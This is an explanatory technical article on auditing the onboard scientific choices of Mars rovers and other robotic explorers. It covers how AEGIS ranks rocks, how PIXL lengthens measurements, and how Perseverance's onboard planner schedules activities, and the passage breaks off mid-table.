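# Auditing the scientific decisions of autonomous robotic explorers

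## Why robotic explorers decide without review, and what an audit must establish

Robotic explorers are vehicles that gather scientific evidence in places people cannot easily reach: Mars rovers, spacecraft that orbit or fly past other worlds, and uncrewed undersea vehicles. Scientists traditionally chose each measurement and sent the machine a timed list of commands. Some explorers now carry software that makes part of the choice on the spot. The software may pick a rock for a laser to strike, lengthen a measurement where the chemistry looks interesting, or steer an underwater vehicle through a patch of plankton. Nobody sees the choice until after the machine has acted.

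Auditing such a choice means examining it afterwards, using the evidence that survives. Much of the experience comes from two NASA rovers: Curiosity, which has worked in Gale Crater since August 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in Jezero Crater in 2021.

### Delay, contact windows and the planning cycle

A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth when the planets are closest and 22.4 minutes when they are farthest apart, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network* page. A question and its answer therefore take between 6 and 45 minutes. That delay rules out steering a rover by hand, but limited contact time and slow data transfer are a larger problem. The rotation of Mars puts Earth out of each rover's sight for about 12 hours a day, and a rover's own radio can send data to Earth only slowly. The rovers therefore send their science data to orbiters, at up to two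 million bits per second, and the orbiters forward it to Earth. Between February and May 2026, three orbiters relayed an average of about 3.2 gigabits (roughly 400 megabytes) a day for both rovers combined. NASA lost contact with another orbiter, MAVEN, in December 2025 and declared its mission over in June 2026; the others have taken over its share of the traffic.

These limits shape a daily cycle. Mission teams count time in sols, Martian days of about 24 hours 40 minutes. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical sol for Curiosity. The team sends the rover a plan in the Martian morning (the uplink). The rover carries out the plan in blocks, often taking measurements, then driving, then photographing its new surroundings. It returns its data through passing orbiters (the downlink). The team then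 checks the rover's health and the results of the last plan, agrees on new activities, converts them into commands, verifies the commands and sends them at the next opportunity.

The most important relay pass is the "decisional" pass, the last one whose data reach Earth before the next planning shift begins. The rover must take any pictures the planners need before that pass and then stay where it is. If it drove on, the planners would be choosing targets at a place it had already left.

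The team mostly works daytime shifts on Earth, but a Martian day, or sol, is longer than an Earth day, so the rover's schedule drifts relative to the team's. Sometimes the end-of-day data arrive too late for planning to start, and the rover begins the next sol without new instructions. Engineers call these sols "restricted" because what the rover may do is limited until the team catches up. As of 2017, restricted sols made up 41% of Curiosity's mission.

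A rover can lose working time after a drive because scientists choose its targets from pictures, and nobody on Earth has yet seen the rocks around it. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains that the team could then schedule only work that needs no fine aim, such as wide panoramas, pictures of the sky or analyses in the onboard laboratory. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) examined the lost time in three of Curiosity's campaigns. At Pahrump Hills, the rover's first exposure of the bedrock at the base of Mount Sharp, 5 of 19 sols brought no substantial progress because the team lacked data after a drive. The same was true of 4 of 24 sols and 3 of 24 sols in the other two campaigns. The rover also had enough spare energy and idle waking time for an estimated 72, 62 and 70 more hours of work in the three campaigns.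 Not all of those hours were lost to waiting for Earth, because planners also padded their time estimates and could prepare and check only a limited number of commands in one shift. Since 2016, Curiosity has used some of the time after drives to study targets that AEGIS, its onboard software, selects for its laser.

A rover can wait for instructions, and a lander usually stops when something goes wrong and leaves the problem to people on Earth. A spacecraft on a flyby cannot stop. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) worked through an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where a plume might erupt during a short pass and be gone before any instruction could arrive. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for future space systems, also accepts that at certain destinations people cannot take part in decisions that must be made that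 quickly.

### Automation, autonomy and the scientific decision

Much of what a machine does unsupervised involves no delegated choice about science. In *AI for Science in Space*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) use "automation" to mean running defined procedures, which may include feedback, branches and planned recovery. A drill that backs off when its motor stalls would be automated in this sense. They keep "scientific autonomy" for delegated decisions about acquiring or interpreting evidence, within objectives and limits people set. On their account, showing that a machine made a scientific decision requires an explicit objective, a meaningful baseline, and proof that the evidence it had gathered changed what it chose.

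The line between a delegated choice and a scripted procedure is thin, because people wrote the rules for both. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance, measures a rock's composition point by point and stays longer on points that meet criteria scientists supplied. Although this could be called a branch in a procedure, nobody on Earth knew in advance which points would qualify, or whether any would, and the readings determined where the extra measuring time went. PIXL's developers describe this as the first autonomous decision on another planet based on real-time compositional analysis. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts it as adaptive measurement but notes that measuring the selected points for longer tests nothing about the points the instrument passed over.

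A scientific decision is a choice of what to observe, how to measure it or which data to keep. An operational decision only keeps the vehicle safe or moving. Perseverance's driving software, ENav, makes operational decisions, and the rover used it for about 90% of 32.1 km of driving. Wang and colleagues give the example of holding a temperature steady, which an experiment may need but doesn't help distinguish between hypotheses.

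Whether people can review a decision also depends on where it is made. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) recounts how engineers used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help plan driving for the Perseverance rover. They worked on Earth and checked the plan on a digital twin of the rover before uplink, while they could still correct it. When software on Mars selects a target and measures it, people have no chance to correct the choice first.

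Choosing a camera's exposure can be a scientific decision, though it is harder to classify because it looks like housekeeping. In one of the Neptune scenarios, Castano and colleagues have onboard software adjust a camera's exposure time, and the number of frames it adds together, according to the noise in the pictures and the space available for downlink. If a faint plume were rising from Triton, a short exposure would leave it below the noise, and scientists who received the picture might conclude that the moon was quiet. They would see the plume if the software chose a longer exposure or added more frames. The setting would therefore determine which of the two conclusions the evidence could support. Wang and colleagues likewise list the choice of a setting beside the choice of a target.

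A camera setting can be treated as a scientific choice if a different setting could have changed what scientists were able to conclude. By this test, an exposure routine would be merely operational on a camera used only to find boulders in a rover's path. The classification depends on how people use the data, and that use can change. On Curiosity, AEGIS looks for targets in navigation camera images, so an exposure suited to driving can affect which rocks become candidates for the laser. An auditor may therefore need operational records to review a scientific choice.

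### Auditability and its neighbours

Auditability is the extent to which a later reviewer can establish, from surviving evidence, what a machine chose, by what process, from which alternatives and under whose authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an AI agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability as both an organisational and an engineering matter, and includes whether data are accessible as well as whether they exist, so a complete log would be insufficient if no reviewer were allowed to open it.

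People often use three other terms in place of auditability. Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for a choice in terms a person can follow. Transparency is openness about how a system works and where its operators use it. Accountability means that a person or body must justify the choice and bear the consequences. In the table's example, a rover finishes a drive, its software ranks five rocks, and the laser strikes the palest. The table gives four versions of what happens next, each with one of the four properties and without the other three.

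| Property present | What exists after the choice | Why the other three are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | A closed archive holds the picture, all five candidates with their scores, the settings, the software version and the name of whoever approved the run. Appointed reviewers can open it. | The scores come from a neural network that nobody can put into reasons. The public learns nothing, and nobody has a duty to justify the result. |
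| Explainability | The rover returns a correct statement that brightness decided the ranking. | The software has erased the picture and the scores, so nobody can check the statement. The code is secret, and nobody must answer for the choice. |
| Transparency | The space agency publishes the code and the settings. | The ranking uses a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the rover kept no record of what it saw. Nobody must answer for the choice. |
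| Accountability | A named scientist must defend the use of laser time before a review board. | The scientist has no records and no reasons to offer, and the agency keeps the system's workings secret. |

The archive in the first version identifies who approved the run, but nobody is accountable for it. Recording who approved a run doesn't oblige them to answer for it, and a mission can do either alone.

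### The four questions of an audit

An audit of a scientific decision must establish what the machine chose, why it chose that, whether the choice was scientifically good, and who is responsible for it.

An auditor can be uncertain what the machine chose even when the data arrive intact. Wang and colleagues point out that a spectrometer may return a reading from an unintended target, so the auditor needs to confirm the command and the measured spot separately. The auditor also needs to know which alternatives the machine rejected, and human planning is a poor benchmark for recording them. Gaines and colleagues reviewed Curiosity's operations reports and found good notes on why a given activity was in a plan, but the link to the campaign's aims was not always clear, and experienced planners had dropped many options without writing them down. Software could in principle save every candidate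 it considered, which would leave a fuller account of the rejected options than the human team did.

An auditor can explain why the machine made a choice by identifying the picture it had, the settings in force, and the rule that used them to rank the options. Even a complete explanation doesn't show whether the choice was good. The software may apply its criteria correctly to terrain for which scientists would never have written them, so that the process works but the science suffers. It may also misread a shadow as a rock, fire, and by luck hit a mineral that changes the campaign, despite the faulty process. Judging the choice requires knowing what else was within reach and what the scientists hoped to learn. Telemetry alone can't establish who is responsible, because that also depends on the roles of the people and institutions involved, including those who set the criteria, wrote the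 software and approved its use.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, instead divides an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether the agent complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Compliance is too narrow a standard for an explorer, because a rover can respect every limit and still spend its laser time on a rock of little scientific interest. Whether the evidence can be trusted, however, affects every answer an auditor gives about a rover.

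The same framework allows a verdict of "undecidable" when a required piece of evidence is missing. If the rover discarded its list of candidates, an auditor cannot tell whether it passed over a better rock, and should not report that it chose well. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that the policy, the scope, the records and the rule for reaching a verdict must all be fixed before the check begins. Otherwise, a reviewer who already knows that the pale rock was interesting could pick a standard that the rover's choice was bound to meet. This requirement is a reasoned proposal, and the paper acknowledges that its method has not been tested.

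### From one expected outcome to many

A command sequence fixes what a conventional spacecraft will do and when, so engineers can predict its state closely and check it simply by comparing the prediction with the returned data. They look for a fault if the two differ, and otherwise have good reason to think that all went well.

Delegating decisions to the spacecraft weakens both inferences. Operators of an autonomous spacecraft send it their intent, meaning the goals, priorities and limits it should observe, and onboard software works out the activities. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) note in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that small differences in the vehicle's state or surroundings can then lead to very different courses of action, all of them "nominal", the engineers' word for behaviour that correctly carries out the intent.

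In the imagined flyby of Triton, the software is allowed to interrupt its mapping to photograph a plume. If the map comes back with a strip missing, the software may have detected a plume and turned the camera towards it, as the scientists wanted. The camera may instead have reset itself, so that the software had to replan around the lost time, or the detector may have mistaken noise for a plume. The gap in the map would be the same in all three cases, although something went wrong only in the last two.

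Results that look right can also hide a fault. If a subsystem starts to underperform, the onboard software may reschedule tasks around the weakness and still deliver the most important observations. Castano and colleagues therefore want operators to inspect the spacecraft's state closely even when the results look normal. They also propose comparing the executed plan with the many outcomes the team simulated before uplink, rather than with a single prediction.

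That comparison can show that the spacecraft's course of action was one of those foreseen. To learn why the spacecraft took it, operators need the information the software had at the time, such as the images it searched for a plume. In their 2021 study, Castano and colleagues warn that the long delays and low-bandwidth links that justify autonomy can also prevent the spacecraft from sending this information to Earth, in which case people must fill the gaps with models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software.

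## How a rover chooses a rock or a measuring point

The software that picks science targets on Mars follows rules simple enough to work through by hand. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), which runs on both Curiosity and Perseverance, finds rocks in a picture, measures a few visible properties of each, and ranks the rocks by a weighted sum of those properties. The software in PIXL, Perseverance's X-ray instrument, compares each reading with a short list of chemical patterns and measures for longer at any point whose reading matches one.

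AEGIS grew out of the Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System (OASIS), a research project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that developed ways for a rover to analyse its own pictures and respond to what they showed. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity ran software that compared successive pictures to look for moving dust devils. In 2010 Opportunity became the first rover to use AEGIS, which chose rocks for the rover's panoramic camera to photograph through 13 colour filters. Engineers sent a version to Curiosity in October 2015, and the science team has used it routinely since May 2016.

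### Finding rocks in a picture

On Curiosity, AEGIS aims ChemCam, an instrument that vaporises a spot about half a millimetre wide with a laser and identifies the chemical elements in it from the light the vapour gives off. ChemCam works from up to seven metres away, but it has to be given a target. Before AEGIS, the team's only way to use the laser straight after a drive was "blind targeting", in which the rover fired at a fixed position relative to itself and measured whatever was there, often soil.

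An AEGIS run starts with a stereo picture from the navigation cameras. The planners have already chosen where the cameras will point, and therefore which part of the landscape can supply a target. *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) describes how a program called Rockster then finds candidate targets in the picture. Rockster calculates how sharply the brightness changes across the image and links the sharpest changes into lines. Many of these lines come from other features, such as the horizon or the texture on a rock's face, rather than from the edge of a rock. Rockster therefore breaks the lines into fairly straight fragments, joins fragments whose ends lie close together, and fills in the background to leave enclosed shapes, each of which becomes a candidate.

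Rockster detects rocks only as closed outlines, so it can mistake a small crater for a rock and may miss a rock whose edge fades into its own shadow. The operators can adjust the balance between false detections and missed rocks. For ChemCam they usually choose settings that reduce false detections, even though Rockster then finds fewer of the real rocks, because a shot at the wrong thing wastes an observation.

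AEGIS next computes a set of numbers for each candidate:

- **Brightness** is the average grey value of the pixels inside the outline. AEGIS also calculates how much the values vary, as a rough stand-in for texture.
- **Size** has several measures, including the area in pixels, the largest circle that fits inside the outline, and an estimate of true size from the stereo pair.
- **Shape** covers how elongated the candidate is and how rugged its edge is. The ruggedness score is the square of the perimeter divided by the area.
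- **Location** includes the distance to the candidate and its direction from the rover.

Geologists have reasons to care about each of these properties. Brightness can hint at a rock's minerals, and shape can hint at its origin and history. But these properties are measured from an image, and shadow and the angle of the sun change how bright the same rock looks.

### The target profile

Scientists tell AEGIS which targets they want through a target profile, which the AEGIS papers call a "target signature" or "scene profile". The profile contains filters that remove candidates and weights that rank the rest.

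A filter excludes candidates by setting a limit on any of their computed properties. The team normally excludes anything more than seven metres away, because the laser cannot reach it, and may exclude very small shapes because they are probably mistakes. AEGIS also applies safety filters, which remove candidates that overlap the rover's body and, as Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2015) explain in *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission*, candidates close to the edge of the picture. The laser fires at a grid of points, and a grid centred near the edge could aim the instrument outside the area that planners had checked for the sun, which can damage its optics. The filters can therefore exclude a good rock for reasons unrelated to geology.

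AEGIS gives each surviving candidate a score:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one property, such as brightness. Each α is +1 or −1 and determines whether a high or a low value counts in the candidate's favour. Each β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the property matters. The team can change the filters and weights every time it uses AEGIS, and decides how many of the top-ranked candidates the laser will measure.

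JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* (2016) describes an AEGIS run on July 14, 2016, Curiosity's 1,400th sol, after the rover had driven about 13 metres. AEGIS was using a profile that favoured bright bedrock over darker rocks, which in that area tended to lie loose on the surface. It chose a pale patch about 5.6 cm across. Within 30 minutes of the navigation picture, ChemCam had fired at nine points on the patch and photographed the area before and after. The chemistry matched a sandstone unit that the scientists already knew.

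### Three rocks and two profiles

The following example uses invented numbers. A rover stops in front of a pale slab, a dark boulder and a grey cobble. All three pass the filters. Brightness and size are each on a scale from 0 to 1.

One profile favours bright, large targets, giving brightness a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5. The other favours dark, large targets, using the same weights but reversing the sign for brightness.

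| Rock (invented values) | Brightness | Size | Score, bright profile | Score, dark profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pale slab | 0.9 | 0.4 | **1.10** | −0.70 |
| Dark boulder | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | **0.20** |
| Grey cobble | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

The slab scores highest under the bright profile, with 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.10. The boulder scores highest under the dark profile, with −0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20. The rocks, picture and software are the same in both cases, so the different result comes entirely from the one sign the scientists changed.

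A reviewer can also use these numbers to work out how much would have had to change for the slab to lose. With the weight on size kept at 0.5, the scientists would have had to cut the weight on brightness from 1 to below about 0.29 before the boulder overtook it. A change in the light could have altered the result much more easily. If the slab had been in shadow and its measured brightness had fallen to 0.3, its score under the bright profile would have dropped to 0.50, and the cobble would have won with 0.65. AEGIS would then have passed over the palest rock in the scene despite applying the profile correctly.

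The example puts both properties on the same scale. Without a common scale, the weights alone could mislead a reviewer, because an area of several thousand pixels would count for far more than a distance of a few metres even if the distance had the larger weight. So the reviewer needs the units and any scaling as well as the profile.

### Aiming the instrument

After AEGIS chooses a rock, it has to choose where on the rock to fire the laser. In the version for Curiosity that Estlin and colleagues described, it finds the largest circle that fits inside the rock's outline and centres the laser's grid on that circle. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly different rule for Perseverance, where AEGIS uses the target's centroid, or average position. The two points nearly coincide on a round rock, but the centroid of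 a crescent-shaped rock could fall outside it. To explain why the laser struck a particular spot, a reviewer therefore needs to know which rule AEGIS used.

On Perseverance, the measurement can follow immediately or wait until later in the plan. The onboard planner, a separate program, can influence when activities run. If the rover or its arm moves in the meantime, AEGIS cancels the measurement because its safety checks no longer apply.

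The process is slow by the standards of modern computers. Curiosity's processor runs at 133 MHz, and AEGIS must work within 16 megabytes of memory. *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2016) reported that selecting a target typically took four to eight minutes, including taking the picture and doing the stereo calculation.

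AEGIS has a second mode, pointing refinement, for targets that people have already chosen but the rover may miss. The mast that aims ChemCam has an uncertainty of about 2 milliradians, or roughly a centimetre at five metres, but some of the most interesting mineral veins are only a few millimetres wide. Before AEGIS, the team might have had to photograph the result, send a correction and try again, sometimes over several days.

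With pointing refinement, the rover aims where the team told it to and takes a close-up through ChemCam's telescope. AEGIS finds the veins or other small features in that picture, ranks them by the team's criteria and moves the aim to the best one. According to the 2016 account, this added 90 to 100 seconds to an observation. Scientists control much more of the decision than when AEGIS chooses a rock from a whole landscape, but a close-up can contain several veins, and the software chooses which one the laser hits. The team can also run the two modes in sequence, so that AEGIS picks a rock in the wide picture and then a feature on that rock.

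### How often AEGIS found what scientists asked for

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evaluation of AEGIS. It covers the software's first year of routine use on Curiosity, when the science team used it 54 times in 11 months. The results come from ordinary operations, not a controlled trial. Over 2.5 km of driving into terrain the rover had not visited before, AEGIS selected the material that scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, against about 24% expected without intelligent targeting.

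The mission's scientists defined the preferred material through the parameters they gave AEGIS. According to *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*, Curiosity was crossing the Murray formation, a thick body of mudstone that may have settled in ancient lakes, and the scientists wanted to know whether its chemistry changed over time. To find out, they needed many measurements of bedrock, and soil or loose rocks would have helped little. The 93% therefore measures how well AEGIS followed its instructions, not whether each measurement was scientifically worthwhile.

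JPL describes the 24% comparison figure as the rate expected from blind targeting. It shows how much AEGIS improves on firing at a fixed spot, but not how AEGIS compares with a geologist looking at the same picture. Engineers who had built the system were also among those who reported the result.

Results over a longer period were similar. JPL reports a preferred-target rate above 86% for AEGIS between sols 1343 and 2830, about four years, compared with under 20% for blind targeting. Over 90% of AEGIS's targets in that period were outcrop or rock, compared with under 40% for blind targeting. ChemCam's average output also rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol after AEGIS came into use. JPL calls this a 25% increase, although the two averages give 22%. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of AEGIS from other changes in how the team worked.

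By May 11, 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. On Curiosity's sol 1612, an AEGIS target yielded the highest chlorine reading ChemCam had ever made. On Perseverance, AEGIS measurements once showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the team moved on without spending time on a sample. An onboard choice can thus influence people's later decisions, including where to send the rover.

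### AEGIS on Perseverance

Perseverance carries SuperCam, a successor to ChemCam that adds other ways of measuring rocks with light. NASA reported in 2022 that the first tests of AEGIS on Perseverance only took pictures, and that engineers adjusted several parameters over successive tests before letting the software fire the laser. The team could not adjust the parameters for individual runs until an expanded version came into use in February 2023.

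The default profile favours light-toned outcrop because bedrock in Jezero Crater is usually paler than the loose material around it. Francis and colleagues found that this profile works across many kinds of terrain. Where there is little bedrock, AEGIS commonly chooses a loose rock. In scenes with only a few small, dark or shadowed rocks, it sometimes chooses a pale patch of soil between them because Rockster has outlined the soil. Scientists sometimes want soil measurements, but they did not request these. Such unrequested soil targets are a small minority of cases, and are apparently more common where the soil looks rough.

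AEGIS occasionally finds no usable target. After one drive, the camera happened to face west and upward, with the sun in the image. Rockster found very few candidates, and AEGIS rejected all of them because it could not estimate their distances reliably. The planners pointed the camera away from the west on later sols of that drive campaign.

These failures are rare enough that AEGIS now supplies a large share of SuperCam's data when the rover is travelling quickly. During an 83-sol drive of 2.44 km between Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel, the team used AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans. AEGIS selected half of the 112 targets that SuperCam's laser measured, and people selected the rest. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS selected every target.

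### Adaptive sampling on PIXL

PIXL makes its choices on a much smaller scale. The rover's arm holds it close to a rock, usually over a patch that another tool has ground flat, while PIXL scans the surface overnight. At each point it sends X-rays into a spot about 0.12 mm wide and records the X-rays that come back, whose energies show which elements are present. A common scan covers 5 by 7 mm in 2,337 points. It takes about ten hours, with 10 seconds of measurement per point plus the time to move between points.

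A longer measurement gives a cleaner signal, but the rover doesn't have time to take one at every point. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the instrument selects points for longer measurement. After each 10-second reading, it checks the result against a set of rules, and if a rule matches, it typically measures the same point for another 30 seconds. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the measuring time, so going from 10 seconds to 40 doubles it. The team limits the number of long measurements, normally to 45 per scan, which adds 22.5 minutes.

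To apply the rules, the software reduces each reading to 22 numbers. Most of them give the strength of the signal in an energy band around the peak of one element, after subtraction of the background. A typical rule is also a list of 22 numbers, or weights. If ψ is the reading and w is the rule, the software triggers a long measurement when

(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as 22-dimensional vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The threshold β sets how closely they must agree. Because the formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, the total strength of the signal cancels out. The rule therefore responds to the proportions among the elements and does not directly measure how much of a compound is present.

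The PIXL team wrote its rules in two ways. The earlier method starts from a triangular diagram, in which the position of a point shows the relative amounts of three constituents. If scientists want to find measuring points where constituent P makes up more than a fraction t of the total of P, Q and R, they can rearrange P / (P + Q + R) > t to (1 − t)P − tQ − tR > 0. The rover can't calculate P, Q and R properly, because that takes software on Earth, but the team found that a weighted sum of the 22 numbers approximates each one. Substituting those sums into the inequality gives a single list of weights, which becomes the rule. This method works even for a compound that PIXL has never detected on Mars.

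Once the team had tens of thousands of readings, it replaced all of these rules with learned ones. The scientists labelled every past point by whether its composition, as calculated on Earth, exceeded a chosen threshold. A standard fitting program then found the weights that best separated the two groups. The scientists still had to choose the threshold, which affects the weights. For chromium oxide, the team compared 27 candidate rules, each trained with a different threshold, and settled on 2.25% by weight because that rule found many of the right points and few wrong ones. The rules for copper and zirconium are simpler and respond to an unusually large change in one energy band.

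The team trained the rules on scans up to sol 751 and tested them on twelve later scans, from sols 847 to 921. Results varied greatly between compounds.

| Rule | Points above the threshold that received a long measurement | Long measurements on points below the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chromium oxide | 126 of 128 (98%) | 19 of 145 (13%) |
| Phosphorus oxide | 54 of 58 (93%) | 22 of 76 (29%) |
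| Titanium oxide | 25 of 29 (86%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |
| Manganese oxide | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 1 |
| Carbonates | 68 of 556 (12%) | 85 of 153 (56%) |

Lawson and colleagues report false positive rates below 0.7% for every rule. Their figures match the share of all below-threshold points that received a long measurement, although the caption gives a different formula. There are so many below-threshold points that this rate stays low even when more than half of a rule's long measurements fall on them. Some of those measurements had an identifiable cause. For example, a strong calcium signal can spill into the phosphorus band and trigger the phosphorus rule where there is hardly any phosphorus.

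The carbonate rule had a harder task. PIXL cannot detect the X-rays from carbon, so scientists on Earth infer carbonates by comparing the readings from its two detectors. The software on Mars adds those readings together before it applies any rule, which removes the information the scientists used to label the training data.

The extra time helped modestly with the rare minerals. It increased the total measuring time on spinels, which are rich in chromium or titanium, by 39% to 263%, and on phosphates by 44% to 300%. The measured amounts of the main elements usually stayed the same within error, but the longer measurements exposed several false detections of trace elements. In one scan, the short readings had suggested zinc and yttrium in the spinels, but both fell below the detection limit once the new data were added. The longer measurements changed nothing for carbonates, partly because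 carbonates were so common in those scans that the short readings had already covered them well. The same 22.5 minutes would otherwise have enlarged a typical scan by about 6%.

The budget for long measurements mattered as much as the rules. PIXL cannot save a long measurement for a better point later in the scan, because it has no data on the points ahead. Ten of the twelve scans used their entire budget. On sol 865, PIXL had taken its 45th long measurement by point 1,254 of 2,581. Three points rich in zirconium, one of the elements the team had written a rule for, came later in that scan, the first at point 1,277. Simulation showed that the rule would have caught all three if any of the budget had been left.

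### What a reviewer can check, and what stays hidden

The choices that AEGIS and PIXL make are unusually easy to audit. AEGIS ranks candidates on a few properties, using weights that scientists wrote down beforehand. Anyone who has those weights and the measured properties can recompute the scores and see which rock came second, by how much, and what would have reversed the order. Auditors of a language model that chose targets would have no comparable list of weights. On Perseverance, scientists who come across the data later can also tell from a target's name that a machine picked it. JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS for the First Time* gives the example of AEGIS_0442B, the second rock that the software targeted on sol 442.

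PIXL's scans are also easy to follow from point to point, because each one has its own index number in the public archive (NASA, 2026). However, the rover reports only that a long measurement took place, not which rule triggered it, so the team had to run each rule separately on Earth to find out.

A rule can be hard to interpret even when its weights are known. The chromium rule is easy to read because its largest weight by far is on the chromium band. The titanium rule puts its largest weight on cerium, which looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know that the two elements' signals overlap. The carbonate rule has similar positive weights on germanium, manganese, sodium, potassium and magnesium, and Lawson and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat inscrutable". A reviewer can verify exactly how that rule reached its result but may be unable to give a geological reason for it.

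The largest gap in AEGIS's choices comes before the ranking begins. If Rockster fails to close an outline around a rock, AEGIS never measures, filters or scores it, so even a complete list of candidates would omit it. In the invented example, a larger, paler fourth rock might have stood beside the slab, with one side too shadowed for Rockster to outline. The table would be the same, and the slab would still appear to be the best rock available.

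A reviewer can find a rock that AEGIS missed only by checking the navigation picture, which shows only the direction the planners chose. The ChemCam settings make missed rocks more likely because they favour fewer false detections over finding every rock. If the missed rocks tend to share a trait, such as soft edges or a coating of dust, the measurements will under-represent rocks with that trait, however fairly AEGIS ranks the rocks it detects.

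PIXL doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it takes at least a short reading at every point in the scan. A reviewer can go back to the readings from sol 865 and see the zirconium-rich points that the instrument didn't measure for longer. But the rover may have driven away before anyone notices that a longer measurement would have been useful.

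## How an onboard planner decides which measurements happen

AEGIS and PIXL choose what to measure once the rover has started an activity. On Perseverance, a separate program called the On Board Planner determines when activities start and whether some of them happen. It took over this work on October 5, 2023. The planner builds the rover's schedule from time, energy, temperature and an order of priority that people on Earth supply, and it does not assess rocks or minerals.

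### From a timetable to a set of conditions

Before it had the onboard planner, Perseverance followed a master sequence, a list of commands that fixed when each activity would start, when the rover would nap and when its heaters would run. As on Curiosity, human planners padded their estimates of what each activity would need. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a finding from Curiosity that activities used 28% less than their allowance on average. If a drive ended early, the rover waited for the next start time.

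The team now sends a plan file instead. For each activity, the file gives a range of permitted start times, an expected duration, a priority and any conditions that other activities must meet first. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) lists three types of activity: communication, mandatory and optional. The planner cannot move communication windows, so it fits everything else around them. Optional activities run only if enough time and energy remain. The team requires mandatory activities, but the planner can still fail to find room for them.

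### How the planner fills a sol

The planner goes through the activities in order of priority. For each one, it rules out any permitted start time that would break a limit, such as the maximum power the rover can draw at once or the lowest battery charge the team will accept. It then schedules the activity at one of the remaining times and updates its forecast of the rover's resources. If no valid time remains, it leaves the activity out.

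Energy is scarce because the rover uses more power when awake than it generates, so the planner also schedules when the rover sleeps. Motors and some instruments must be warm before the rover can use them. Warming them takes longer and uses more energy early in the day, when Mars is colder, but two activities that use the same heated part can share one warm-up. The energy an observation needs therefore depends on when it runs and which activities are scheduled next to it.

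Dependencies between activities determine how far the effects of a failure spread. In one test that Parjan and Gaines describe, engineers set up a chain of four activities, A to D, and made B run so long that C could no longer start in time. In one version, D required C either to have finished or not to have been scheduled, and D went ahead. In the other, D required C to have finished, so the planner dropped D as well, although there was still time to run it. The planner behaved correctly in both versions, and the outcomes differed because of the condition people had written into the plan.

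A plan file can hold up to 100 activities, but the planner considers only some of them at a time to limit computation. It takes more from the waiting list as activities finish, so an observation can be missing from an early schedule just because the planner has not considered it yet.

### When the schedule changes

A companion program, the plan controller, handles small deviations. It runs about once a second and can start an activity early if the rover is idle or delay it if a heater is not yet warm. If the delay grows too long, the controller cancels the planned start and the planner looks for another time.

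Larger deviations lead to a new schedule. According to Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, the planner builds one when:

- a new plan takes effect or the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, or the controller cancels or aborts it;
- an activity ends much earlier or later than expected;
- a timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake.

In flight, the planner has run 5 to 55 of these rounds per sol, averaging about 16. A sol therefore has no single schedule that a reviewer could compare with the results. An observation may drop out in one round and return in a later one, so its absence from one schedule does not prove that the rover never made it.

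### Why the planner does not reconsider

Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, describe the rover's planner as a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". Once it has placed an activity in the schedule, it never undoes that placement within the same round, even if a later activity doesn't fit.

The rover's computer limits how many schedules the planner can consider. It is as slow as Curiosity's and shares its time among about 90 software tasks, some of them critical to the rover's safety. Ten activities can go in more than 3.6 million orders, and each order would need its own energy and heating forecast. Even without backtracking, the planner's running time includes terms that grow with the square and the cube of the number of activities, according to JPL's model. The engineers wanted each round of planning to take less than an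 estimated 30 seconds, and the average in the first year of operation was 6 seconds.

The drawback is that the planner can miss a workable schedule. The following example uses invented numbers, ignores energy and heating, and assumes that the planner always uses the earliest valid start time. After a drive, the rover has two observations left, which cannot run at the same time because both need the mast. The mosaic of nearby rocks has the higher priority, takes 40 minutes and must end by 14:30. The movie of passing dust devils takes 20 minutes and must end by 14:10.

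| Schedule (invented times) | Drive ends | Rock mosaic | Dust-devil movie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
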